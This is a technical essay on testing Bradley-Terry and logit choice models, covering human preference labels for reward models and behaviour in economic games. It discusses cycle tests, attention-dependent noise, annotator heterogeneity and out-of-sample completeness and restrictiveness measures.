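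They ran the test with both logistic and normal errors and found substantial departures from both in the larger groups, so changing the shape of the noise would not make the model fit. But they counted votes separately by which answer came first, so a tendency to favour the first answer would count as a violation even if the cycle sums were zero. According to their theory, when people compare every pair k times, the smallest typical error in the choice probabilities that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Halving it takes four times as many labels per pair.

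Luo and Liu run a more basic test of whether the votes contain more of a common ranking than random votes would. Any connected set of comparisons produces a fitted ranking, even if people vote by tossing a coin. For eight language models in the LLaMA family, one set of scores explained 80% of the variation in vote margins, compared with an average of 26% when Luo and Liu randomised the directions of the margins. This is strong evidence that there is some common ranking, but not that Bradley-Terry describes it correctly.

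### Why most preference datasets barely test the model

Pukdee and colleagues describe a typical dataset for training a reward model as a set of prompts, each with one preferred response and one rejected response. Each prompt contributes only one comparison, and annotators almost never compare responses across prompts, so the comparisons usually form no loops. A sufficiently flexible reward network can therefore give each pair whatever difference in reward fits its label.

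Even the choice probability for a single pair is unknown if only one person labels it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 cases, but in only 59% of the cases where they had first called that response slightly better. If we ignore ties and assume that every pair is equally hard, 68% agreement implies that a person picks her usual favourite about 80% of the time, so about one label in five favours the response she would usually reject.

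A real network can't fit every label separately, because it gives similar responses similar rewards. This restriction on its predictions comes from the network rather than from Bradley-Terry. If the network predicts badly, the model of choice may be wrong, or the network may be missing some feature that people care about.

Some datasets satisfy the model because of the way developers build them. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry holds automatically if, for each prompt, one process supplies the preferred response and another independently supplies the rejected one. Suppose a strong language model writes the preferred responses, producing A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a weak one writes the rejected responses, producing them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. Among pairs that contain A and B, the odds that A is the preferred response are (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.2) = 2.5.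 The odds of B over C are also 2.5, and the odds of A over C are 6.25, which is 2.5 squared. The cycle sum is exactly zero even though no person compared the responses, so a perfect fit to data like these is not evidence about human choice.

### Labels that would permit a test

A direct test needs at least three responses to the same prompt, comparisons that form a loop, and several labels on each pair. Some recent studies come close to meeting these requirements. To evaluate AI judges, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) arranged six responses to each of 20 prompts in a circle and had annotators compare each response with its two neighbours, so each prompt supplies one cycle sum. Each pair has five labels, which is too few for a useful test of one prompt. If most shares are near 70%, the cycle sum has a standard error of about 2.4, so only a sum beyond about 4.7 would be significant.

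Counting circular triples can be misleading because, under Bradley-Terry, noise alone produces circles in up to 25% of triples when each pair has one label and the responses are equally good. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports lower rates, between 4.7% and 15.3%, for three AI judges. Counting also discards information when each pair has many labels. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 items with ten numerical scores per pair and a cyclic pattern among a few of the items. Counting circular triples detected the pattern 8% of the time, while a test using the sizes of the differences detected it 82% of the time.

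The direction of the circles is more informative than their number. If each pair gets one independent label, the probability of the circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is the product of the three choice probabilities. The ratio of this probability to that of the opposite circle is exp(cycle sum). Under Bradley-Terry the cycle sum is zero, so the two directions are equally likely whatever the rewards are. If instead A beats B, B beats C and A beats C with probability 70% each, the first circle has a probability of 14.7% and the opposite circle 6.3%.

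A researcher could use this to test the model with a single label on each pair. Suppose a developer collects a short, a medium and a long response to each of 1,000 prompts, and the labels form a circle for 200 of the prompts. If short beats medium, medium beats long and long beats short in 125 of them, and all three results are reversed in the other 75, the z-score is 50/√200, or 3.5. The test allows rewards and β to differ between prompts. It also allows rewards to differ between annotators, as long as each annotator follows the model and one annotator labels all three pairs for a prompt. The test would miss violations that run in different directions for different prompts, and annotators who remember their earlier answers could distort the result.

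Repeated labels on the same triples would remove the first of these limitations, because the researcher could estimate each cycle sum separately and see which kinds of response cause the violations. For example, if the sums were near zero for short factual answers but large for long arguments, a developer could trust the reward differences for the factual answers. In another simulation by Singh and Davidov, with uneven numbers of comparisons, a test of every pair detected a cyclic pattern among three items 11% of the time. Restricting the test to pairs with at least ten comparisons raised this to 68%. With a fixed budget, labeling a few loops many times is therefore better than spreading the labels over every pair.

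### Ranking responses with a false model

A developer may reasonably use Bradley-Terry without believing it is true. If the goal is to find good responses, not predict exact choice probabilities, the rewards only need to be in roughly the right order. When every pair has the same number of labels, the order of the fitted rewards is the order of total wins, which is a sensible summary of the votes whatever process produced them. Using a single reward also takes little computation, since a system can rank a thousand responses by scoring each one once. The small loss in the Chatbot Arena data suggests that the approximation can be very good on average.

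This defence is weaker when the top responses are close together, because a small error can then change which one ranks first. Luo and Liu found that removing 139 of 20,670 English-language votes, or 0.7%, changed the top-ranked language model from GPT-4 to Claude Instant. Some of that sensitivity would exist even if Bradley-Terry were true. But training pushes a system towards whichever responses have the highest fitted reward, so mistakes at the top matter more than the average error suggests. The defence also fails if annotators compare some pairs much more often than others, since total wins then depend on which others each response was compared with.

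### General preference models

Some researchers have replaced the reward with a general preference model, which directly estimates the probability that people prefer one response to another. They usually argue that preferences can be circular. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes this to different qualities dominating different comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which three people have different but transitive preferences, yet their combined votes form a circle where each response beats the next by two to one. When fitted to these votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives the responses equal rewards and predicts an even split on every pair.

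A system with no reward to maximise can instead look for a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each propose a response and people vote for the better one. At the equilibrium, no other way of responding wins more than half the votes against it on average. For the three people, the equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. In Xing's example, the equilibrium is to always give A, which wins 60% of the votes against either rival. The general model therefore avoids the reversal without any assumptions about attention.

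General preference models have practical drawbacks. Early ones take two responses as input, so the number of comparisons needed to rank K responses grows with K². *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes explicitly splitting preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. A general model also can't distinguish an even split between two equally good responses from an even split that arises because annotators overlooked a serious flaw in one. Xing makes this point about any method that learns only from people's choices.

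In its most flexible form, the general model has a separate free probability for every pair, so it fits any set of pair shares and cycle sums can't refute it. But it still requires the probabilities of A over B and B over A to add up to 1, regardless of how the screen presents the two responses. If people choose A 65% of the time when it is on the left and 50% of the time when it is on the right, the model fails unless the researcher adds position to it. The probability must also stay the same from week to week and can't depend on which other responses an annotator has just read. Researchers can test these restrictions by repeating pairs in a different order or alongside different responses.

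Limiting the cyclic part makes the model more testable. One way is to give each response a reward r and two further scores, a and b, and set the log odds of i over j to

r(i) − r(j) + a(i)b(j) − b(i)a(j)

The last two terms let the model fit many circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. With 20 responses, the model has at most 60 free parameters to explain the choice shares for 190 pairs. That leaves at least 130 restrictions, compared with 171 for Bradley-Terry, so the model still rules out most patterns of choice.

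## What happens when the amount of noise may vary

Data that fail the cycle test may still be consistent with a single reward. The test assumes that β is the same for every pair, but people probably judge some pairs more carefully than others. Letting β vary between pairs is a natural repair, but the model then allows much of what the Boltzmann formula ruled out when β was fixed.

### A separate β for every pair

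In Xing's model of limited attention, the log odds of choosing i over j are

ℓ(i, j) = η(i, j) + β(i, j)[r(i) − r(j)]

where β(i, j) is the attention the pair receives and η(i, j) is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left. Suppose there are no default tendencies. Any rewards that rank the majority's choice higher in every pair then fit the data exactly. The researcher only has to set each β to the pair's log odds divided by its difference in reward.

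For example, if people choose A over B, B over C and A over C 70% of the time each, no constant β fits their choices. If β can differ between pairs, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 fit, with a β of 0.85 for A and B and for B and C, and 0.42 for A and C. Rewards of 100, 1 and 0 also fit, with a β of 0.85 for B and C and just under 0.01 for the two pairs that include A. We can therefore infer the order of the rewards from the choices, but nothing about the distances between them.

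This model still rules out circular majorities, in which most people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. With three items, six of the eight possible patterns of majorities fit a ranking. With five items, only 120 of the 1,024 patterns do, so the restriction becomes severe as the number of items grows. But this restriction is the same as weak stochastic transitivity, and the studies described earlier found few clear violations of it.

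Letting default tendencies take any value removes even this restriction. Xing proves that any rewards, combined with any levels of attention, can then fit any choice shares. For example, if people choose A over B 70% of the time, a researcher can still claim that B is worth 5 more than A. With β at 1, a default of 5.85 in A's favour produces the 70% share.

Defaults that follow a regular pattern can also mislead a researcher. Suppose annotators like concise answers, whatever their quality, and the default for each pair is the difference in how much they like the two answers' conciseness. If β is constant, every cycle sum is zero and the data pass the test. But if A is better than B by 1 on careful reflection, and the default favors B by 1.5 because B is more concise, annotators choose A only 38% of the time and the fitted reward is higher for B.

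Choices alone can't distinguish a genuine tie from a pair in which annotators overlook a serious flaw, because the choices in the formula depend only on the product of β and the reward difference.

Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Suppose a researcher knows β and knows that one response is better by exactly 1, but not which one. Xing's lower bound implies that the researcher needs at least 4 labels to keep the risk of error to 5% if β is 1, about 325 if β is 0.1 and about 32,400 if β is 0.01. Pairs whose labels split almost evenly are the most informative to label when β is constant, but labelling them wastes most of the budget if the split is even because the labellers are inattentive.

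### One β across games

The model can lose testable content in a similar way even when experimenters know the payoffs. In a choice between two actions, some value of β fits any share for the better action between 50% and 100%. If experimenters re-estimate β whenever the payoffs change, as Haile and colleagues say most studies did, they can therefore test only monotonicity in such choices, meaning that people choose the better action at least as often as the worse one.

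If β is constant, the model makes a much sharper prediction about how the size of the stakes affects choices. In the matching pennies game with X at 9, the logit QRE for a β of 1.10 has Row choosing Up 75% of the time and Column choosing Left 25% of the time. If the experimenter quadruples every payoff and β stays the same, these shares should fall to 59% and 17%, much closer to the Nash equilibrium. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested predictions of this kind in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) and found little support for them, but the model fitted significantly better when they allowed people to differ.

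Practice also seems to affect the amount of noise. Haile and colleagues note that in both McKelvey and Palfrey's original study and the later centipede experiment, the best-fitting amount changed as players gained experience.

The evidence from auctions is harder to interpret. In *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) studied why people bid more than theory predicts when each bidder knows only their own value for the prize. Their treatments varied the cost of bidding too high relative to the cost of bidding too low. A model with one parameter for noise and one for risk aversion closely matched the distribution of bids, and they call the estimates "consistent across treatments". Haile and colleagues, however, cite this study as a formal rejection of a single error distribution.

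Both descriptions could be accurate, because a formal test can detect differences too small to affect the fit much. Such a difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the noise is literally constant, but someone who only wants to forecast bids might reasonably ignore it.

### Pooling people who differ

A group can appear to have a changing β even if every member's β is constant. Suppose all annotators agree on the rewards of three items, which are spaced one unit apart. Half of the annotators are careful, with a β of 3, and the other half answer at random, with a β of 0. When comparing two neighbouring items, the careful annotators choose the better one 95% of the time and the random ones 50% of the time, so the group chooses it 73% of the time. When comparing the two extreme items, the careful annotators choose the better one 99.8% of the time, but the group still chooses it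 only 75% of the time.

Given 73% for each neighbouring pair, Bradley-Terry predicts 88% for the extremes. With 100 labels on each pair, the cycle sum would have a z-score of about 2.2, which is enough to reject the model at the 5% level even though each annotator's choices follow it.

A researcher who estimated β for this group from one size of reward difference at a time would get these results:

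| Difference in reward | Pooled share for the better item | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 1.49 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.98 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 75% | 0.27 |

The estimate of β falls as the stakes rise because the half that chooses at random never improves. This may partly explain why a single β has done badly across games, and it is consistent with McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's finding that allowing for differences between people helped.

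If we fit one β to all three pairs, using equal numbers of labels and the true rewards, we get about 0.71, less than half the group's average of 1.5. Golman reports that this downward bias is systematic, citing a companion paper, *Homogeneity Bias*. An analyst who ignores differences between people will therefore tend to underestimate their average rationality, and the fitted model will predict badly in other games.

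Pooled choices can still be evidence against this explanation. Suppose everyone shares the same rewards, nobody has a negative β, and the same mix of people labels every pair. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the pooled share choosing A over C can't be lower than the share choosing A over B or the share choosing B over C. It also can't be higher than the Bradley-Terry prediction from those two shares, because careful annotators already choose the better option almost every time in both pairs and can improve only slightly, while careless annotators hardly improve at all.

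In the example, the share for the extremes must therefore lie between 73% and 88%. A share of 92% would show that differences in β alone can't explain the choices. Differences in rewards can produce such an excess. In the earlier example that mixed coding and writing prompts, the pooled share was 88%, while Bradley-Terry required 83%.

Recording who gave each label solves much of the problem, since the cycle sums must still be zero for each annotator. Without that record, a group in which half the people guess looks the same as a group in which everyone guesses half the time. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* uses the same kind of mixture to allow for random answers.

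In games, people's beliefs about each other's noise matter too. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2009), in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, considered two versions of the logit model in which β differs between players. In one, players know how β is distributed in the population, and in the other they underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs. *Homogeneity Bias* reports that letting β differ between players improved the fit to data pooled across games. But it also cites Tsakas (2005) for showing that mixtures of logit players can approximate other quantal response models. A researcher who puts no limits on the distribution of β therefore gives up much of the logit formula's testable content.

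### Tying β to something measurable

A researcher can let β vary and keep the model testable by making β depend on features recorded in advance, such as response length. With six responses to one prompt, a constant β leaves ten restrictions on the choice shares for the 15 pairs. If β has one value for pairs of short responses and another for all others, the ratio of the two values uses up one restriction and leaves nine. A separate β for each pair uses up all ten.

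The cycle test needs only a small change, which is to divide each pair's log odds by its β before adding them around the loop. Suppose C is a long response, and β is half as large for pairs that include it. If people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, they should choose A over C 78% of the time, instead of the 84% that a constant β implies. A very different share would show that the reward model or the assumption about length is wrong. The researcher has to choose the features that β depends on before looking at the cycle sums, because with enough candidates, some would remove almost any violation.

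Horter and colleagues list earlier schemes that relate β to the type of feedback, the annotator's expertise, or the difficulty of the comparison. Some schemes estimate difficulty from clicks and time spent, and others from a model's predictions. These schemes are testable only if they restrict β enough. If the difficulty estimate could take any value for each pair, the scheme would be no more testable than a free β.

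Researchers can measure differences between people most easily when they know the true gap between the options. Xing reanalysed an experiment published by Tavares, Perona and Rangel in 2017, in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. With the gap measured on a scale of 0 to 3, individual estimates of β ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of 1, the logistic model with these estimates predicts that the least sensitive person chooses correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%.

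This is good evidence for giving each person a separate β in a perceptual task, but weaker evidence about attention, because eyesight and effort also affect the estimates. Developers could do something similar with AI outputs by planting errors of known severity in some responses, but they would first have to establish how much each error matters to people.

### Deriving β from the cost of attention

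Rational inattention is an economic theory in which people choose how much to find out before they decide. It offers a reason for β to vary. Xing uses a formula that Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay published in 2015. The person maximises

expected payoff − κ × I

where I is the mutual information between the evidence and her choice, which measures how closely the choice follows the evidence. The number κ is the cost of a unit of information. If she sometimes chooses each option, the solution is

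P(a | evidence) = P(a) exp(u(a)/κ) / Σ P(b) exp(u(b)/κ)

where the sum runs over the options b. Here u(a) is the payoff of option a given the evidence, and P(a) is how often she chooses a on average, over all the evidence she might encounter. So β is 1/κ, and options she usually chooses get a head start. This head start is a default tendency, but the researcher can't adjust it freely, because P(a) must equal the average of the choice probabilities that the formula produces.

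Suppose exactly one of two answers is correct. Choosing it pays 1, choosing the other pays nothing, and κ is 0.5, which makes β equal to 2. If she initially thinks the two answers are equally likely to be correct, she chooses the correct one 88% of the time. Now suppose she knows that the first answer is correct in 70% of cases. According to the formula, she will choose the first answer 96% of the time when it is correct and 30% of the time when it isn't.

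So 88% of her choices of the first answer are correct, as are 88% of her choices of the second. The ordinary Boltzmann model, with β at 2 and no default, predicts 95% and 76%. An experimenter who controls the payoffs and the initial probabilities can therefore distinguish the two models. In this symmetric case, a clear difference between the two accuracy rates would refute the attention formula for every value of κ. The exception is when she is initially more than 88% sure of the first answer, because checking is then no longer worthwhile and she always chooses that answer.

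A weaker prediction, which doesn't depend on this measure of information, is that her accuracy can't fall when the payoff for a correct answer rises and the cost of each way of gathering evidence stays the same. If it did fall, she could have done better overall by swapping the strategies she used at the two payoffs. In 2015, Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean also gave the theory a revealed-preference formulation, which starts from observable choices.

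These tests are hard to apply to people who label AI outputs, because the researcher doesn't know the rewards or what the annotators expect. The cost of attention may also differ between prompts. If κ can take any value for each query, as Xing allows, then 1/κ is as unconstrained as β was. Xing also describes the model for labels as motivated by this theory rather than derived from it. This is because the formula gives probabilities for a particular state of the evidence, but a researcher may see only an average over many states.

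Developers could make the theory more useful by varying the bonus annotators get for accuracy on the same set of responses with planted errors. If larger bonuses reliably made annotators less accurate, that would count against any version in which they choose how closely to attend by maximising payoff minus a fixed cost function.

### Response times

Response times may contain information that labels don't about the size of a difference. People in the bar experiment took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target angle, and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Xing estimates that one response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, compared with 0.0001 bits for one label. The label carried 0.33 bits about the gap's size and direction together.

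A single label is unlikely to give much information about the size of the gap in value between two bars. Repeated labels on the same pair give more, because the share of choices for the better bar depends on β times the gap. Response times add information only if they help separate β from the gap.

Suppose a researcher assumes that each person decides faster when the difference in reward is larger. If a person ranks A above B and B above C, they should be fastest when choosing between A and C, whatever the shape of the noise. If they take 2.0 seconds to choose between A and B, 1.9 between B and C, and 2.3 between A and C, no single reward function can explain the times. When the options are texts, the researcher must also allow for reading time, since a long response takes longer to read even when the choice is easy.

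Response times could help identify the random annotators in the pooling example. If they ignore the content, their times shouldn't depend on the size of the difference, while careful annotators' times should.

It is less clear that response times can do what Xing wants, which is to distinguish a close pair from one with a hidden difference. In the bar experiment, larger gaps were also easier to see, so the times may have reflected how easy a gap was to see rather than its size. An annotator who overlooks a serious flaw might take as long as someone comparing two equally good answers, or might decide quickly because the flawed answer reads well. A researcher could test this by planting serious but inconspicuous errors and comparing the times on those pairs with the times on genuine ties. If the times were the same, they couldn't be used to tell the two kinds of pair apart. Xing acknowledges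 that the bar task involves perception rather than preference, and recommends that annotation platforms release the response times they already record.

The experiment also tracked where people looked. An extra second spent looking at one bar instead of the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, compared with 1.14 for one step of real difference. Looking longer may influence the choice, or people may look longer at the bar they are already about to choose.

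### Lowering β for labels that look biased

Horter and colleagues propose reducing β for labels that probably reflect a cognitive bias. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that bias influenced the annotator's choice. The label then gets

β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(θ − D))]

where θ is a threshold and k sets how abruptly β changes around it. In their larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40, so β fell from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rose from 30% to 50%. In practice this comes close to deleting the suspicious labels.

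The test questions each had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. In one well-known example, people read about a politically active woman and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, though this is impossible. The labels were simulated, with the biased answer chosen three times as often as the correct one. Before training on these labels, a language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with β fixed at 1 lowered this to about 2%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%.

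A single question with three biased labels and one correct one shows why this works. The fitted reward favours the correct answer only if the correct label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. A β that depends only on the question can't meet this condition, because it is the same for all four labels. In the smaller experiment, a version based only on the question was correct 9.4% of the time, no better than the 9.9% for a constant β. A version based on the chosen response was correct 54.6% of the time.

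If β depends on the chosen response, the formula no longer models how people choose. Suppose the correct answer has a reward 1 higher than the biased one, and β is 1 for labels that choose the correct answer and 0.1 for labels that choose the biased one. The formula then gives the two choices probabilities of 73% and 48%, which add up to more than 100%. The method is a way of weighting evidence, so choice frequencies alone can't refute it. No positive β could explain why most people choose the worse answer, although a default tendency could.

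The weights are based on the assumption that labels the judge flags are worse guides to what people want than labels it doesn't flag. Simulated annotators can't provide evidence for this, but a researcher could test it by asking real annotators to reconsider both kinds of label with more time and better information. If they changed their minds equally often in both cases, the method would be discarding good labels. If they reversed most of the flagged choices, a low β would be too small a correction, because those labels would be evidence for the opposite preference.

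Another useful comparison would be with a system trained on the judge's opinions alone. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but those comparisons can't show how much the human labels contributed. In the larger dataset, the judge correctly identified the more biased response in 82% of pairs. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the trained model did over 80 percentage points better than a constant β. For the four types on which the judge was less than 55% accurate, the improvement was at most 1 point. If training on the judge's opinions alone worked equally well, the method would mostly be replacing people's preferences with the judge's.

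The settings also need a test on new data, because Horter and colleagues chose k and θ using questions whose correct answers they knew. In the larger dataset, they also used 20 labelled examples per type of bias to correct the judge where it was systematically wrong. There is some evidence of transfer between the datasets, since a model trained on the smaller one correctly answered 44.3% of a sample of anchoring questions from the larger one, compared with 37.7% for the original model.

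Those questions still had correct answers, whereas many comparisons of AI responses depend on taste. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. If annotators understand why the judge flagged their choices and still stand by them, that would be evidence against the judge.

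## Tests by predicting choices not used in fitting

Extra parameters improve a model's fit to existing choices but don't necessarily improve its predictions of new ones. If every pair of options has its own β, the noisy-rational model can match any share above one half for the better option, but it predicts little about a new pair, whose β nobody has estimated. To predict choices on that pair, the researcher has to decide what carries over from the old ones: the reward, the shape of the noise, β itself, or a rule that sets β from features of the pair. When the noise or the reward is free, data can refute only these assumptions about what carries over, and predicting new choices tests them directly.

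Prediction also exposes overfitting, in which a model matches chance patterns in the data used to fit it. The risk is small for a model with a single β fitted to thousands of choices. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that economic models with just a few parameters don't strictly need out-of-sample tests. Testing such models on new problems still shows whether the β that worked in some situations also works in others.

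### Which choices to hold back

Suppose people make 100 choices on each of 20 pairs of options, and a researcher holds back ten choices from every pair. A table of how often people chose each option in the other 90 choices will predict the held-back ones about as well as anything could, even though it contains no theory of choice. Its success shows only that people's behaviour was stable. If the researcher instead holds back five whole pairs, the table has no entries for them. The Boltzmann model can still predict those choices, provided the remaining pairs link all the options through a chain of comparisons.

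With three options, this is the cycle test in another form. The cycle test checks whether the share for the third pair differs from the model's prediction by more than chance would allow, while a prediction test measures the size of that difference.

For this reason, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, switched from splitting their data by individual observation, as they had in an earlier version of the work, to splitting it by game. This keeps all the choices from one game on the same side of the split, which protects better against overfitting. For cross-validation, they divided the games into ten parts, fitted the model to nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test.

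Splitting the data by game still leaves the same people in both the fitting and test data. This is fine for predicting how the same population will play a new game, but not for a developer who wants to predict the choices of new annotators. If one annotator supplies half the labels and always picks the longer answer, a reward model can learn that habit and do well on the annotator's other labels. Holding out all the labels from some annotators would reveal the problem. Similarly, if the goal is to predict choices on new prompts, all labels for one prompt belong on the same side of the split.

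Splitting by observation is reasonable for measuring how much of the predictable behaviour in a given set of problems a theory captures, rather than how well it extends to other problems. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) splits the data this way for that purpose.

### Completeness

A prediction error is hard to interpret without knowing how small it could have been. As Fudenberg and colleagues point out, predicting the direction of a stock price correctly 55% of the time would be a striking success, but the same accuracy for the movement of a planet would be a failure. They therefore compare a model's error with two others:

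completeness = [e(naive) − e(model)] / [e(naive) − e(best)]

Here e is the expected error on new data, "naive" is a crude rule such as guessing at random, and "best" is the best possible prediction from the same measured features. Completeness is therefore the share of the possible improvement over the naive rule that the model achieves. With many choices on each problem, a table of average responses gives a good estimate of e(best).

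In their first application, 179 students stated the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of each of 50 lotteries. Predicting that each payment would equal the lottery's average prize gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and may value money in a nonlinear way, reduced this to 67.38. Most of the remaining error arose because different people gave different answers to the same question, and even the table of averages had an error of 65.58. The theory's completeness is therefore 36.43/38.23, or 95%. A version of expected utility theory, in which people do not distort probabilities, reached only 11%.

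A model can have high completeness and still fail a formal test. When people choose three options with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in shares of 20%, 20% and 60%, those shares rule out every value of β. Yet the closest Boltzmann model, with a β of about 0.76, predicts 13%, 28% and 59%. Its squared distance from the true shares is 0.011, compared with 0.107 for guessing a third each, so it is 90% complete. That may be good enough for a researcher who wants a forecast, but the misfit should be more worrying to someone who wants to infer rewards from the shares, because under the model the true shares imply that the first two options are equally good, when the second is worth 1 more.

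Completeness also depends on which problems the researcher includes. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a model of how many steps ahead players reason was 68% complete in one set of games and 97% complete in another. In the second set, one action was much better than the rest against an opponent who plays at random.

### Restrictiveness

A model can be nearly complete because it describes people well or because it can describe almost anything. To separate these explanations, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, fitted models to invented data. They drew random patterns of behaviour, f, that obey only some weak background assumptions, such as that people prefer more money to less. For each pattern they calculated

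δ(f) = d(model, f) / d(naive, f)

where d(model, f) is the distance from f to the closest prediction the model can make with any parameters. A δ of 0 means that the model fits the pattern exactly, and a δ of 1 means that it does no better than the naive rule. Restrictiveness is the average of δ over all the random patterns. Completeness is 1 − δ for the real data, so the two measures are on the same scale.

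If the rewards of two options are known and the invented shares for the better option are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the Boltzmann model with a positive β fits every share above one half exactly. For shares below one half, it can do no better than predict an even split, so its restrictiveness is 0.5. If the rewards are unknown, the model fits every share and its restrictiveness is 0.

Fudenberg and colleagues applied both measures to lotteries and to games in which each player has three actions:

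| Model | Data | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, three parameters | Lotteries | 95% | 0.29 |
| Prospect theory, probability distortion only | Lotteries | 91% | 0.49 |
| Expected utility | Lotteries | 18% | 0.81 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | Games | 44% | 0.92 |
| Logit level-1 | Games | 73% | 0.93 |
| Logit cognitive hierarchy | Games | 73% | 0.82 |

Prospect theory's 95% is less impressive given its restrictiveness of 0.29, meaning it removes 71% of the naive rule's error even on invented data. Counting its parameters would not have revealed this flexibility, because it has only three.

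The logit level-1 model is a Boltzmann model with one parameter. Each player works out the payoffs as if the opponent picked actions at random, then responds noisily. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that players reason different numbers of steps ahead. Those who reason zero steps choose randomly, and the rest make no errors. A third model, which combines the two, improved completeness by only 0.2 percentage points over logit level-1 and lowered restrictiveness by 0.11. None of the three models removed more than 28% of the naive error on any invented pattern, so the 73% that logit level-1 removed on real choices is good evidence for noisy responses to payoffs. It is not evidence for QRE, because players in logit level-1 have incorrect beliefs about each other.

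In 1991 Reinhard Selten proposed a simpler measure of flexibility, the fraction of possible data sets that a model fits exactly. The areas given earlier for matching pennies are examples of this measure. By that measure, a QRE with one β for both players is as restrictive as possible, because its predictions form a curve, which has no area. Restrictiveness takes into account that many outcomes may lie close to the curve.

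The measure depends on the distribution from which the researcher draws the invented data. When Fudenberg and colleagues changed that distribution slightly, the restrictiveness of prospect theory ranged from 0.17 to 0.41. Comparisons between models are therefore meaningful only if they use the same invented data.

Both measures use the best-fitting parameters, so committing to a value of β in advance does not improve the score. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends completeness to theories that specify how likely each parameter value is. Two theories can share the Boltzmann formula and have the same ordinary completeness, even if one puts most of its weight on values of β that fit badly. The extended measure gives that theory a lower score.

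### Predicting play in new games

Wright and Leyton-Brown assembled 13,863 choices from 142 games in ten earlier studies. They converted all the payoffs to cents, so that a single β could apply to every game, and compared QRE with models of limited reasoning. QRE and a related model of noisy reasoning predicted better in five data sets, and two models of limited reasoning predicted better in five others, including the combined data set. Quantal level-k, a 1994 model with both noisy responses and a limited number of reasoning steps, predicted best overall.

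They report that, in the combined data, quantal level-k made a typical set of held-out choices about 10^109 times as likely as random guessing did. The ratio is this large because such a set contained nearly 1,400 choices. On average, the model gave each choice only about 20% more probability than guessing would. A cognitive hierarchy model without noisy responses gave about 16% more, and QRE gave less than that.

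Nash equilibrium did much worse still. In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to at least one action that someone took, so Wright and Leyton-Brown had to add a chance of random play before they could score it.

In a much larger study, *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) have since shown where the remaining errors come from. They collected 93,460 choices in 2,416 computer-generated games with two actions per player. Each participant played 20 different games against changing opponents, with no feedback between games. A table of averages can't predict a game it doesn't contain, so the researchers estimated the best achievable prediction with a neural network trained on the other games.

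The preprint, by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), gives separate scores for QRE, which the table combines with the main results:

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| QRE | 76.5% |
| QRE with risk aversion | 78% |
| Noisy response to a random opponent, with risk aversion | 82% |
| QRE with risk aversion and possibly wrong beliefs about others' noise | 86% |
| Noisy response to a random opponent, with risk aversion and β set by the game | 91% |
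| Noise, beliefs and depth of reasoning all set by the game | 97% |

QRE with one β for all the games therefore captures most of what the network can predict. Letting players misjudge how noisy their opponents are raises QRE's score from 78% to 86%, which suggests that QRE is wrong to assume correct beliefs when people face a game for the first time. It might do better with experienced players.

In the last two rows, a second neural network sets the amount of noise from the payoff table. The network has to predict β for games it has never seen, instead of having a new β fitted to each game after the choices are known, so a bad rule would have lowered the score. According to Zhu and colleagues, people were noisier in games that were harder to think through. The researchers built an index of complexity from features of the payoff table and tested it on 500 new games. People took longer over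 games that scored higher on the index and felt less sure of their choices. The correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24, but the researchers had not used response times or confidence to build the index.

The figure for Nash equilibrium uses only the correlation between predicted and actual shares. By squared error, Nash equilibrium did worse than predicting 50% for every game (0.163 against 0.088), because it often predicts that everyone will choose the same action. Even a perfect model would have a squared error of roughly 0.004, because about 39 people made each choice and the observed shares vary by chance. The network's error was 0.007 and QRE's was 0.027. By squared error, QRE would be about 73% complete if measured against a perfect model, compared with the study's 76% when measured against the network.

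The 500 new games also allowed the strictest kind of split, because both the games and the people were new. Zhu and colleagues fitted each model to the main experiment and used it to predict choices in the second. The QRE model that allows players to have wrong beliefs had a squared error of 0.017, slightly lower than its 0.018 in cross-validation. Its few parameters therefore carried over, at least to games generated by the same program and played for similar stakes.

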